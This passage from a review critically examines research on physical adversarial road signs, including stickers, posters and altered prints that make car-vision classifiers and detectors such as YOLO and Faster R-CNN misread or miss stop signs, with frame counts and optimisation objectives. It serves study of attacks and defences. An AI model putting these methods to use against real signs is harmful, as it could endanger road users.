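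Cropping also helps to explain why these patterns kept working as the distance changed, while those of Lu and colleagues did not. LISA-CNN takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. With the camera from the earlier example, a stop sign is 32 pixels wide at about 23 m. Closer than that, the software shrinks the crop to the same size, so the classifier gets nearly the same picture from 20 m as from 5 m. Farther away, the crop has less detail, but this degrades solid rectangles less than a fine-grained pattern. A detector that searches the full frame doesn't get this consistent view of the sign. The group shared its data with Lu and colleagues, who addressed that difference in the autumn.

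Later drives with other patterns also fooled classifiers at high rates. *GRAPHITE* (2020) tested two altered stop signs in a private car park, using a classifier for German signs. The classifier read one as a 30 km/h limit in 97.5% of frames and the other as a pedestrian sign in 82.1%. In simulation, the same two patterns had worked in 86% and 79% of views, so the simulation, if anything, slightly underestimated their success.

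### Why sampling and voting didn't help

Eykholt and colleagues expected a self-driving car to take a majority vote over its sampled frames before acting. A pattern that fooled the classifier in only a few frames would not change the result, so they wanted one that worked over a wide range of distances and angles.

Lu and colleagues had relied on the same kind of vote to protect the car, but here 28 of 33 readings were wrong, and all 28 were "speed limit 45". If the wrong readings had been spread over many labels, "stop" might still have won. The group reports shares of frames, not vote outcomes. Still, the correct readings all came in the last 5 feet, so a rolling vote would have switched to "stop" only when the car was practically at the sign.

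Sampling every fifteenth frame instead of every tenth hardly changed the success rate. This is expected if the classifier misread the sign for one long stretch and then read it correctly for a short one, because sampling less often removes frames from both in about the same proportion. The sampling interval would matter more for a pattern that worked only in short, scattered stretches, some of which could fall between samples.

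If the phone recorded at 30 frames a second, taking every fifteenth frame gave 2 frames a second, the same rate as Lu and colleagues' webcam. In that case, sparse sampling can't explain why the two drives had such different results.

### A second drive, with altered logos

Sitawarin and colleagues ran a similar test in 2018 with a dashboard-mounted camera and more kinds of objects. They printed altered traffic signs, company logos, and blank circular signs with coloured shapes or text, each computed to make a classifier identify it as a particular traffic sign. The logos and blank signs are appearing attacks.

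The researchers drove towards each print from about 25 m away, and their shape detector automatically cropped the signs from the video frames. They then ran the same videos through a second classifier that they had not used to compute the patterns.

| Altered object | First classifier, average of two prints | Second classifier, best print only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | 92.8% | 96.7% |
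| Logos | 52.5% | 32.7% |
| Blank signs | 96.5% | 97.7% |

Evtimov and colleagues had left open whether a physical pattern computed for one classifier would work on another. Going by the right-hand column, at least some patterns do, though both classifiers were trained on the same German data set. That column leaves out the weaker print of each pair, so its higher figures don't mean that the patterns worked better on a classifier they weren't made for.

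Selection matters even more for the first column. Sitawarin and colleagues computed 440 altered traffic signs and tested them under simulated changes of size, brightness and perspective, where the signs produced the chosen label in only 36.7% of views. For the road test, the researchers picked two that had done well. The 92.8% is therefore a rate for carefully chosen signs, and a typical one would presumably do much worse. The pairing was also easy, because one speed limit sign had to pass for another, and the researchers think this may have contributed to the high rate.

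Their score leaves out frames in which the pipeline detected nothing, which affects the two kinds of attack differently. For a logo, the published rate is an upper limit on how often the false sign appeared. If the pipeline had detected a logo in only half of the frames and mislabelled it in 52.5% of those, the false sign would have appeared in about 26% of all frames. For an altered traffic sign, the car also fails to recognize the real sign in frames with no detection, so counting those frames could only reduce the share in which it gets the sign right.

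The drive also helps show whether a car could filter out such objects. Sitawarin and colleagues note that an ordinary logo usually gets a low confidence and a label that keeps changing as the car moves, so a recognition system can ignore it. In the frames where the attack worked, the classifier's confidence in the altered objects averaged about 95%, so only a very strict confidence threshold would catch them. A check for consistent labels might still have stopped the altered logos, where the attack failed in nearly half of the scored frames, but it would have been unlikely to stop the blank signs.

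### Would a bag over the sign do as well?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked why anyone who wanted to cause crashes at a junction would go to this trouble. An attacker could put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. None of this requires access to the classifier or knowledge of machine learning, and a sign lying on the ground is unreadable at any distance and in any light. A computed pattern takes expertise and may not work on the model in an actual car. Wang and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had still generally tested academic models, which left the effect on commercial systems unclear.

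Gilmer and colleagues also argue that designers must already make self-driving cars safe despite everyday problems with road signs. Wind blows stop signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Recognition systems also misread some ordinary signs. A car that is safe without a stop sign should mostly be safe when it misreads one.

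Eykholt and colleagues shaped their sticker patterns like graffiti because people see defaced signs all the time and ignore them, so the attack would "hide in the human psyche". A stop sign that has been knocked down or covered with a bag also endangers human drivers, and someone will probably report it soon. A stop sign with four rectangles on it still works for people and might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues call these signs "far from subtle", but they accept that less noticeable attacks in general can give an attacker deniability and delay detection.

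It is unknown how much time the stickers would gain an attacker. Evtimov and colleagues thought it reasonable to hypothesise that casual observers would take them for ordinary vandalism, but said that user studies might be needed to test this. Even a road crew that saw only vandalism might replace the sign, which would end the attack.

I find the argument from missing signs strong but not quite complete.

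If a stop sign is missing, the car can still rely on a map or drive cautiously at junctions. A misread sign gives it false information, in this case a 45 mph limit where it should stop. A picture of a speed limit sign pasted over the stop sign would do the same, but human drivers would see it too. The stickers therefore do more harm than simple sabotage only if a false sign makes the car drive more dangerously than a missing one does, or if they stay up longer than a bag over the sign would.

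The objection also applies more to stop signs than to the altered logos. Knocking something over can't make a car detect a speed limit that doesn't exist, but a counterfeit sign can, and perhaps one of those T-shirts can too.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried to avoid suspicion by showing the driver and the camera different signs. Lenticular printing places a ridged plastic lens over two interlaced pictures, so that the visible picture depends on the viewing angle. The team photographed three such signs indoors from 1.9 m, and their pipeline read a different sign when the camera was at a different height. With their lenses, the driver and the camera see different pictures only if their lines of sight differ by at least 12.5 degrees. If the sign stands at the driver's eye level and the camera sits a metre lower, that happens only within about 4.5 m of the sign.

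## Whether the same signs fool object detectors: October 2017 to 2018

In October 2017 Lu and colleagues reported, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, that two ordinary detectors still found the stop signs in the other group's photographs and drive-by videos. By the end of December both groups had made signs that fooled a detector at least some of the time, and they disagreed instead about how large the alteration had to be and from how far away it worked.

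### Two detectors on the sticker videos

Lu and colleagues used the standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, trained on MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They first tested the still photographs in the sticker paper, taken from 5 to 40 feet away, and both detectors found the stop sign in all of them. They then ran the detectors on the low-resolution videos that Eykholt's group had put online and on full-resolution copies the group sent them.

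At low resolution, both detectors found the poster and the stickered sign about as well as a real stop sign. Both did worse on signs that looked small, with or without a pattern, and YOLO began missing them at considerably larger sizes than Faster R-CNN did. At full resolution, YOLO did better than it had at low resolution, and Faster R-CNN found even distant signs accurately.

Lu and colleagues give no frame counts and write that the effects are so strong that "there is no point in significance testing". The boxes around the sign in their videos are enough to show that the patterns didn't make it vanish, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Of the full-resolution video, they write that Faster R-CNN detects the stickered sign "very well", but only that YOLO "detects" it, which may or may not reflect a difference between the detectors.

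A car needs to find the sign early enough, so the most useful measurement would have been the distance at which each detector first found the sign, for both the altered sign and the clean one. If the stickers had reduced that distance from 50 m to 35 m, the detector would still have found the sign in most frames, and someone comparing the videos by eye could easily have called the results similar.

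The experiment was also a hard test for the stickers. Eykholt's group had computed them to make LISA-CNN choose "speed limit 45" out of 17 road signs, but MS-COCO's only road-sign label is "stop sign", so neither detector could have given that answer. A detector could get the sign wrong only by missing it or taking it for another kind of object, such as a kite, and the group had not computed the stickers to cause either mistake. Patterns computed for one model often fail on another, even when both are classifiers. The result therefore shows that these signs didn't fool these detectors, but not how much of the stickers' failure came from the difference between classifying and detecting.

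Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fools a detector, not that detectors are immune.

### Four reasons why a detector might be harder to fool

Eykholt's group had cropped each frame to the sign before giving it to the classifier. Lu and colleagues regard this as a crude imitation of a detector in which a person finds the box, and they give four reasons why it might make an attack look stronger than it is.

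It is hard to dispute that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance when the sign is large enough in the frame. The evidence on angle is mixed. A sign viewed from 60 degrees to the side looks half as wide as it is tall, but it regains its normal proportions if the software stretches the crop to a square. However, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that their stickers still looked too narrow after resizing in photographs from steep angles. They made the real stickers wider to compensate, which they wouldn't have needed to do if cropping had fully undone the slant. Distance matters much more than angle on a drive.

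Lu and colleagues also argue that small inputs are easy to disturb. LISA-CNN receives 32 by 32 pixels, so a pattern needs to change only a few of them. YOLO, they say, divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, so each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. But the sign can fill a small part of such a cell. With the camera from the earlier example, a stop sign 30 m away is 25 pixels wide and covers less than a sixth of a cell, so YOLO has fewer pixels of the sign than LISA-CNN gets from a close-up crop.

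Stickers can also fool classifiers that take higher-resolution images. Eykholt and colleagues put a single sticker on a microwave oven, and Inception-v3, which takes 299-by-299-pixel images, classified the oven as a phone.

The argument about boxes has held up better. Detectors don't place their boxes very accurately, and searching more finely would produce more false detections. The part of the detector that assigns the label therefore receives the pattern shifted and rescaled by varying amounts, which might disrupt the pattern's effect.

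Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had already run into this problem when they attacked Faster R-CNN digitally that March. They computed a faint change to the whole image that would make the detector mislabel every region it had proposed. But the detector sometimes proposed different regions in the altered image, and it could still label those correctly. So they attacked about 3,000 overlapping regions per image instead of about 300, and most new regions then lay close to one they had attacked. The detector's mean average precision fell from 59–72% to 2–6%, depending on the version of Faster R-CNN.

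Shifting boxes are therefore an obstacle, but an attacker can account for them when computing the pattern, as Athalye had done for changes of distance. Xie and colleagues had a much easier task than someone altering a road sign, because they could change every pixel, including the background, and they computed a new pattern for each image.

The remaining argument is that a detector can use context, such as the pole and the roadside, which a tight crop cuts away. YOLO's predictions draw on pixels well outside the final box. Lu and colleagues admit that nobody knew how much this information helped. Eykholt's group later found that its early patterns for YOLO stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, and suspected that context was the reason. But the group had computed those patterns with the sign in one place, so they may instead have been fitted too closely to that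 position.

Lu and colleagues also had a more theoretical doubt. An accurate model gets nearly all ordinary images right, so the images it gets wrong must be rare, even if there is one close to almost any image. They imagined these errors as bubbles or thin tubes in the space of all possible images. But as a camera moves around a sign, the image changes in three ways (two angles and a scale), so a pattern that works from every viewpoint needs a three-dimensional "sheet" of errors. They saw no clear reason why a network's errors would line up with the movements of a camera, and thought it simpler to suppose that close cropping had kept the image almost unchanged.

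They do mention another possible answer. Because developers train networks on many views of each object, a network tends to give every view of an object the same label, and it may do so even when the label is wrong. They wanted compelling evidence before believing this. Athalye's turtle was already some evidence, at least for changes of angle.

### What random cropping showed

Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the 2018 version of their sticker paper. They had cropped the test images by hand to match the ones they had used to compute the pattern. To see how much this had helped, they tested the art stickers again with crops placed semi-randomly, making sure only that most of the sign was in the picture.

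| Classifier | Hand-cropped photographs, targeted | Random crops, targeted | Random crops, any wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 100% |

The attack's success rate fell 30 points on one classifier and 20 on the other, so the careful cropping had made it look stronger. But the attack still produced the attacker's label in most cases, even though nobody had lined up the sign. This result answers the argument about shifting boxes reasonably well, at least for classifiers.

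The last column is harder to interpret. GTSRB-CNN mislabeled 13 of 15 hand-cropped photographs (87%), but 100% of the randomly cropped ones. A likely explanation is that GTSRB-CNN also misreads some badly cropped signs without stickers, since poorer alignment is unlikely to have made the stickers more effective. The group gives no figure for clean signs cropped the same way, which would have shown how often this happens.

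Random cropping also did little to address the other arguments. The software still resized every crop to 32 by 32 pixels, so distance still had little effect on the picture. The classifier did not have to find the sign in a scene, and its input included hardly any of the surroundings, so only a test on a detector could settle whether the signs fooled detectors too.

### December 2017: stickers computed for YOLO

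In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed two coloured rectangles to fool YOLO v2 and stuck them to the top and bottom of a real stop sign. They took several photographs of the sign and filmed a short video with a moving camera. They counted a detection when YOLO was at least 25% confident, which is its default threshold. In the video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close to it.

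In a blog post from the same month, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported that YOLO detected the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet (roughly 1 m) away, which is far too late for a car to brake. They added that a real self-driving car "would not see the STOP" and might crash at the junction.

They also ran the video through Faster R-CNN, although they had not computed the stickers for that detector. Their two accounts of the result are hard to reconcile. The note says that the stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in "many" frames, but that one should expect less success than with YOLO. The blog post also says to expect less success, but it gives 3 to 4 feet as the detection distance for both detectors, which would mean that the stickers worked about as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLO. The note includes no frame counts that might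 resolve this.

Chen and colleagues, who were working on their own attack on Faster R-CNN, objected that the video showed only an indoor experiment at short distance and that the note didn't reveal how the group had made the stickers. Both points are fair, and the statement about a self-driving car was a guess about distances the video didn't cover. But the video did provide the kind of evidence that Lu and colleagues had found missing in October, because it showed a standard detector failing to find a physical sign over a range of distances, although a short one.

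### Lu and colleagues fool a detector themselves

That same December, Lu and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They now had signs that fooled Faster R-CNN and, less reliably, YOLO. They called the existence of such signs surprising, for the reasons they had given in October.

As they had planned in July, they now attacked the stop-sign score alone. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and used 12 of the videos to compute a pattern. For a pattern *T*, the computer pasted it onto the sign in every training frame, ran Faster R-CNN, and tried to minimise

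Φ(T) = (1/N) Σ max φ(b)

Here *N* is the number of frames, *b* is any candidate box for a stop sign in a given frame, and *φ*(*b*) is the score for that box. One high-scoring box is enough for the detector to report the sign, so the attacker has to lower the maximum score. Averaging over frames from different distances serves much the same purpose as the random transformations in EOT.

The researchers could hide a stop sign in a single image with a tiny change, but to hide it across many views they had to alter its appearance drastically. They made three such patterns. They digitally pasted the first two into the frames from all 22 videos, and Faster R-CNN found the sign in 1 of 110 frames with the first pattern and 10 of 110 with the second. With the third, by far the most extreme, it found the sign in 1 of 40 frames.

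They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real 30-inch sign, and drove past. This time they reported counts, and they had a control: an ordinary stop sign nearby, though one only 20 inches across. Faster R-CNN found the signs in these shares of frames:

| Pattern | Altered sign, 30 inches | Clean sign, 20 inches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
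| Third, most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly lowered detection. The smaller control makes all three patterns look less effective than they were, because a 20-inch sign appears as small as a 30-inch sign 1.5 times as far away. With a control of the same size, the first two might also have shown an effect.

Lu and colleagues also sorted the frames by distance and background, which makes the result much easier to interpret. For the third pattern, adding up the darker and brighter prints that they tested gives these counts for Faster R-CNN:

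| Background | Distance | Altered sign found | Clean sign found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trees | Far | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Trees | Medium | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Trees | Near | 8 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Sky | Far | 14 of 55 | 20 of 51 |
| Sky | Medium | 3 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| Sky | Near | 48 of 51 | 45 of 51 |

The pattern worked very well in front of trees, especially from far away, where detecting the sign matters most. The brighter print came closest to going undetected for the whole approach. Faster R-CNN found it in 1 of 35 frames and YOLO in 4, while Faster R-CNN found the small clean sign in 29 of 35. In front of the sky, Faster R-CNN found nearly every altered sign at close range and often missed the clean one from farther away.

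Chen and colleagues criticised this test because the sign had so little contrast with its background that even people would have had trouble seeing it. Lu and colleagues themselves suggest that poor contrast with the tree may explain the sequence in which the detector missed the sign. A sign that blends into the foliage is still dangerous, but its pattern is then partly ordinary camouflage, and an attacker could get some of the same effect by painting the sign green.

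Lu and colleagues mostly failed to shrink the alteration to stickers. When they confined the pattern to one region of the sign, it sometimes hid distant signs in digital tests but not those at medium or close range. They had computed their pattern for Faster R-CNN. Eykholt's group made stickers the same month but computed them for YOLO, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The December paper also helps to explain why the July drive failed. The researchers halved the resolution of their digital images and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Faster R-CNN then found the stop sign in all 10 images where a tiny change had hidden it, but it found the signs with large patterns hardly more often than before. The researchers suggest that tiny changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance can upset, whereas the detector recognises a large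 pattern much as it recognises an object. If that's right, it partly solves their puzzle about the sheet of errors, because a network that has learned to recognise objects from many distances would also keep responding to a large, object-like pattern as the camera moved.

In July they had suggested that adversarial examples might turn out to be a mere curiosity. They now accepted that a physical sign could fool a detector, but maintained that this required a large alteration and that the way detectors choose their boxes "acts as a form of natural defense". They also called their examples the first to fool detectors. Xie and colleagues had fooled detectors digitally nine months earlier, so the claim can only be true for physical objects.

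### Indoor and outdoor videos in 2018

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) published their method and first frame counts for detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They tested a poster covering the whole stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, both computed for YOLO v2.

The objective was now almost the same as Lu and colleagues'. YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in total. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them. The group made two other changes to its earlier method. The computer now placed the sign at random positions and rotations in the scene, because the early patterns had failed when the sign moved. It also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because speckled patterns lost their effect as the camera moved away.

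The researchers filmed several seconds of video for each test, beginning 30 feet (9 m) from the sign and stopping when no part of it was left in the picture. These are the frames in which the detector failed to find the stop sign:

| Detector and pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2, poster | 202 of 236 (86%) | 156 of 215 (73%) |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
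| Faster R-CNN, poster | 189 of 220 (86%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 146 of 248 (59%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

The group says it ran the same videos through both detectors, yet the frame totals differ, by as many as 19 frames for the outdoor stickers. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to change the overall result.

This wasn't a drive-by test, and the group left moving vehicles to future work. If the camera recorded 30 frames a second, it covered the 30 feet outdoors in about seven seconds, which is walking pace.

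The short range is the bigger limitation. The group had earlier estimated that a car at 30 mph needs 45 feet to stop, so it would already be too close when the video begins 30 feet from the sign. With equally hard braking, a car could stop within 30 feet only from about 25 mph or less. Whether the faster car stops therefore depends mainly on whether it detected the sign earlier. Eykholt and colleagues report that distance, poor light and sharp angles could each blur the pattern enough to make the attack fail, so a car might detect the sign from about 130 feet away and lose it at 30 feet. The attack's per-frame success rate over the last 30 feet would be high, but a car that remembers the signs it has detected would still stop.

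The success rates for the stickers probably understate the attack because they include frames from the end of the video, where the stickers had begun to leave the picture and YOLO detected the sign very often. Those detections come too late to help. The poster didn't have this weakness, since some of its pattern stays in view as long as the sign does.

The table gives no rates for a clean sign. This matters less here than in long-range tests, because a detector should normally find an ordinary stop sign from within 30 feet. But it might have missed even a clean sign in the last frames, where only part of the sign was visible.

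The two detectors also had different thresholds. The group kept YOLO's detections if their combined score was above 10%, which made it harder for an attack to count as a success, but its version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects with a score of at least 80%. The attack therefore succeeded even if Faster R-CNN detected a stop sign with 70% confidence. Despite this higher threshold, the stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in only 19% of the outdoor frames, which is consistent with the trouble Lu and colleagues had with stickers on the same detector.

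Eykholt and colleagues again argue that a majority vote across frames would miss the sign, since YOLO missed it in most frames. This is true of YOLO within 30 feet. With Faster R-CNN outdoors, however, a majority vote would detect the sign, because the detector found it in 60% of the frames with the poster and 81% of those with the stickers.

The group also tried an appearing attack, with stickers meant to make YOLO detect stop signs on a bare wall. They put several copies on an office wall and a cupboard and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers had spent much less time on these stickers and considered the results preliminary.

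### Which claims survived

The October finding still holds, because nobody has shown that the stickers computed for LISA-CNN fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Eykholt's group had to compute new stickers for the detector it wanted to attack. Tests on classifiers with cropped images are therefore a poor guide to whether a sign will fool a detector.

The suspicion that no physical pattern could fool a detector across many views was disproved after about two months. The weaker claim that fooling a detector requires a much more drastic alteration holds for Faster R-CNN in these experiments. It holds less well for YOLO, which two rectangles fooled in most outdoor frames at short range.

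On the other side, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, a research poster by Evtimov and the same collaborators, makes the strongest claim: "Detectors are not any more safe." The group's own results don't support that. Its adversarial poster for LISA-CNN had fooled the classifier in every sampled frame from a moving car, while the one for YOLO fooled the detector in 73% of outdoor frames from no more than 30 feet away. The research poster's narrower claim, that an attacker can extend the method from classifiers to detectors, was right.

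In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern made with ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues' method, and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 m away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m, well beyond the range of the 2018 videos. A second model in the vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances because the researchers had computed the pattern only for the detector.

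Transfer to other detectors has improved considerably, at least for appearing attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of 95% on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Its fake stop signs worked in 85% of cases on sunny days but only 48% at night, and the drop was largest at greater distances.

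## A parking-lot drive with a real and an altered stop sign side by side

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), from Georgia Tech and Intel, filmed three altered stop signs from a moving car, each next to an ordinary stop sign they had bought. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame of the three videos but found the altered signs in only one frame out of 1,217. The drives began about 200 feet away, whereas Eykholt's group had hidden signs from a detector only within 30 feet.

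### Changing the label in every region

Faster R-CNN proposes several overlapping boxes around a stop sign and labels each one separately, so it can detect the sign even if it labels only one box correctly.

To hide signs from YOLO v2, Eykholt and colleagues lowered the highest stop-sign probability among its boxes. ShapeShifter, the method Chen's group developed, tries to change the label in every box at once. It looks for the altered sign *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

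E[(1/m) Σ L(rᵢ, y′)] + c‖x′ − x₀‖²

*r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the boxes, *y′* is the attacker's label, and *L* measures how far the classifier's answer for a box is from that label. E is the average over random backgrounds, shifts, rotations and changes of size, as in EOT. The last term, weighted by *c*, penalises differences from the original sign *x*₀. For an untargeted pattern, the group set *y′* to "stop sign" and reversed the sign of *L*, which pushes the classifier away from the right answer but not towards any particular wrong one.

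The optimisation requires measuring how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. Faster R-CNN makes this difficult because, between its two stages, it discards boxes that overlap too much with better ones. Each box is either kept or discarded, so there is no gradual change to measure. Chen and colleagues avoided this by running the first stage, treating the surviving boxes as fixed while they improved the pattern slightly, and then running the first stage again. The boxes can still shift as the pattern changes, which had been a problem for Xie and colleagues, but the next step uses the new boxes.

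### Why only the red part changed

The penalty compares pixel colours, which is a poor guide to what people notice. When Chen and colleagues weakened it enough to get a robust pattern, the signs became hard for people to recognise. People are more sensitive to colour changes on light surfaces, so the group altered only the red, not the white lettering. This let them change the red heavily while keeping the word "STOP" legible.

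They computed one pattern to make the detector report a person, one to make it report a sports ball, and one untargeted pattern. They picked those two labels because people and balls are fairly similar to stop signs in size and shape. The choice of label also matters at a distance, because the detector could find very small kites but not very small trucks. A sign altered to pass for a truck would have had little chance of being labeled as one while the car was still far away.

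The patterns are conspicuous. The sports-ball sign looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in its upper right corner, and the group expected people to notice the alterations but still recognise a stop sign. Fainter versions fooled the detector less often in indoor photographs taken from 15 positions. The strong person pattern stopped the detector from reporting mainly a stop sign at 14 positions, compared with 2 for the faint one. The count fell from 14 to 8 for the sports-ball pattern and from 11 to 8 for the untargeted one. The group printed the strong and faint versions on different printers, which may account for some of the gap. The group reports drives only for the strong versions.

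### The frame counts

The group drove towards the two signs in a car park at 5 to 15 mph, filmed in 4K at 24 frames a second, and ran Faster R-CNN on every frame with a confidence threshold of 30%. These are the results for the altered signs:

| Pattern | Frames | Attacker's label | Another wrong result | Nothing detected | Stop sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 405 | 190 (47%) | 0 | 214 (53%) | 1 |
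| Sports ball | 445 | 160 (36%) | 1 (apple and sports ball) | 284 (64%) | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | none chosen | 6 (bird) | 361 (98%) | 0 |

In most frames, the detector found nothing where the altered sign stood. If an attacker wants a car to run through a junction, a missed sign is probably better than the chosen label, at least with the person pattern, because a car that detects a person beside the road has a reason to slow down.

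The low threshold makes the stop sign harder to hide, but it also makes the attacker's label easier to get, because a "person" detected with 35% confidence counts. The paper says the person detections in the video had medium confidence. Indoors, the detector labeled the person pattern "person" at 13 of 15 positions, but with at least 50% confidence at only 9 of them. With a higher threshold, stop-sign detections would therefore still be nearly absent, but the 47% would probably be lower.

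The person pattern also worked beyond the range of the indoor photographs, which ended at 40 feet (12 m). Even if the car had covered the last 40 feet at 5 mph, the camera would have recorded only about 131 frames over that distance, so at least 59 of the 190 "person" frames must have come from farther away.

### What the real sign rules out

Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame, so distance, light, motion blur and the camera can't by themselves explain why it missed the altered one, whereas distance could largely explain the misses in Wang and colleagues' test of YOLO v2. Scoring only the frames in which the detector reads the clean sign correctly, as Eykholt and colleagues recommend, would leave all three results unchanged.

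Comparing the two signs can't show which difference between them caused the different results, because the altered sign was printed and heavily discoloured as well as having a computed pattern. A clean print would have controlled for the printing but not the discolouration. A sign with random blotches of similar colour and contrast would have shown whether the computation mattered.

Other researchers have used such random controls, with mixed results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), which tried to hide cars from an overhead detector, random patterns lowered the detector's confidence, but computed ones lowered it more. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a computed see-through sticker on the camera lens hid 42% of the stop signs in videos playing on a screen, while a random one hid too few to be useful. A random pattern might therefore have affected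 the detection of Chen's sign a good deal or very little.

The wrong labels help to separate these explanations. Random discolouration is unlikely to make a detector report a sports ball in 160 frames, so the computed pattern almost certainly had an effect in those frames. A frame with no detection is more ambiguous, because a badly discoloured print might also go undetected. The untargeted sign was never detected as a stop sign, but almost all of its frames had no detection at all, so its video offers the weakest evidence that the computed pattern was the reason.

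Chen said in *Erasing Stop Signs* (2018), Georgia Tech's news release about the work, that real vandalism doesn't affect these networks much. The paper offers some support for this with four photographs of non-standard stop signs, including ones with graffiti, stickers or weather damage. The detector found all four signs, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. But the group chose the photographs from MS-COCO, the collection used to train the detector, so they may have been among its training images.

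The side-by-side setup also works only for testing a detector, because a complete self-driving car would presumably stop for the real sign whether or not it recognized the altered one.

### The indoor photographs predicted a weaker result

The group had photographed the same signs indoors from the 15 positions that Eykholt and colleagues used. The table gives the detector's top label, with its confidence, for the photographs taken from straight ahead:

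| Distance | Person pattern | Sports-ball pattern | Untargeted pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ft | person, 77% | sports ball, 61% | clock, 35% |
| 10 ft | person, 55% | cake, 34% | clock, 99% |
| 15 ft | nothing | cake, 49% | clock, 99% |
| 20 ft | person, 49% | sports ball, 98% | clock, 99% |
| 25 ft | person, 47% | sports ball, 99% | stop sign, 91% |
| 30 ft | person, 49% | sports ball, 92% | nothing |
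| 40 ft | person, 56% | sports ball, 30% | stop sign, 30% |

The untargeted pattern failed at four of the 15 positions. Two were 5 feet away and 45 or 60 degrees to the side, too close for a car to react. Chen and colleagues attribute the patterns' weakness at 60 degrees to not having simulated slanted views. The other two failures, from straight ahead at 25 and 40 feet, matter more for a drive.

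During the drive, the car must have recorded between 16 and 49 frames, depending on its speed, as it went from 40 to 25 feet from the sign. The detector didn't report the untargeted sign as a stop sign in any of them. It never reported a clock either, although the sign may have left the picture before the car came within 20 feet. The paper doesn't explain why these results differ from the indoor test. The camera, lighting and background had all changed, and the indoor test used only one photograph per position. If those changes can turn a stop sign detection with 91% confidence into no detection, similar changes on another day in another car park might make the detector recognise the sign again.

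*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software, includes a partial check of these results. Its researchers made a new sign with the ShapeShifter code and placed it in a driving simulator. It fooled Faster R-CNN at 12 of the 15 positions, compared with 11 in the original test. The outcome differed only at 25 feet from straight ahead, so the attack again failed at 40 feet. In simulated drives at 10 mph on a sunny day, the detector missed the sign in 91% of frames within 10 m and 67% within 30 m. The simulated sign became less effective with distance, whereas the detector had failed to recognize the physical altered sign as a stop sign from the start of the parking-lot drive.

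### One video for each pattern

The paper reports a single drive with each sign, for a total of three approaches and 1,217 frames. Each approach used a different pattern, and none repeated a sign in different weather or with the two signs swapped. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detectors*, a short paper by Chen and colleagues for a conference in August 2018, describes a plan to let visitors hold the signs in front of a live detector. That would have provided more varied views, but the short paper was written before the demonstration and gives no results from it.

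*SoK* repeated the drive with a printed ShapeShifter sign, making 20 approaches at 10 mph from 300 feet away. The drives were meant to check the simulator, so the paper reports how closely the detector's confidence followed the simulated drive (an average correlation of 0.75) and gives no count of missed frames. A correlation shows whether the confidence rose and fell in the same places, but not whether it stayed below 30%, so the drives can't confirm the nearly perfect counts of 2018.

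It's also unclear how many attempts came before the three successful signs. In *Talk Proposal*, a follow-up by the same group, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) recall that they often had to go back and forth between computing, printing and testing. An attacker with access to the model and a place to practise could do the same. But the published rates are for signs that came out of this process, and a first attempt would probably do worse.

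All three drives averaged only about 7 to 9 mph, so there was little motion blur. Blur might affect a printed pattern differently from the plain red of a real sign.

### Other detectors mostly still found the sign

ShapeShifter requires full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights. To see whether the attack works without that knowledge, Chen and colleagues ran other detectors trained on MS-COCO on the indoor photographs. They write that they tested eight others, but the eight models in the results include the original. The table shows how many of the 15 photographs still produced a stop-sign detection. A detection counts if its confidence is at least 30%, even if another label scored higher, so the original detector's figures are slightly worse for the attacker than those above.

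| Detector | Person | Sports ball | Untargeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-V2 (original) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
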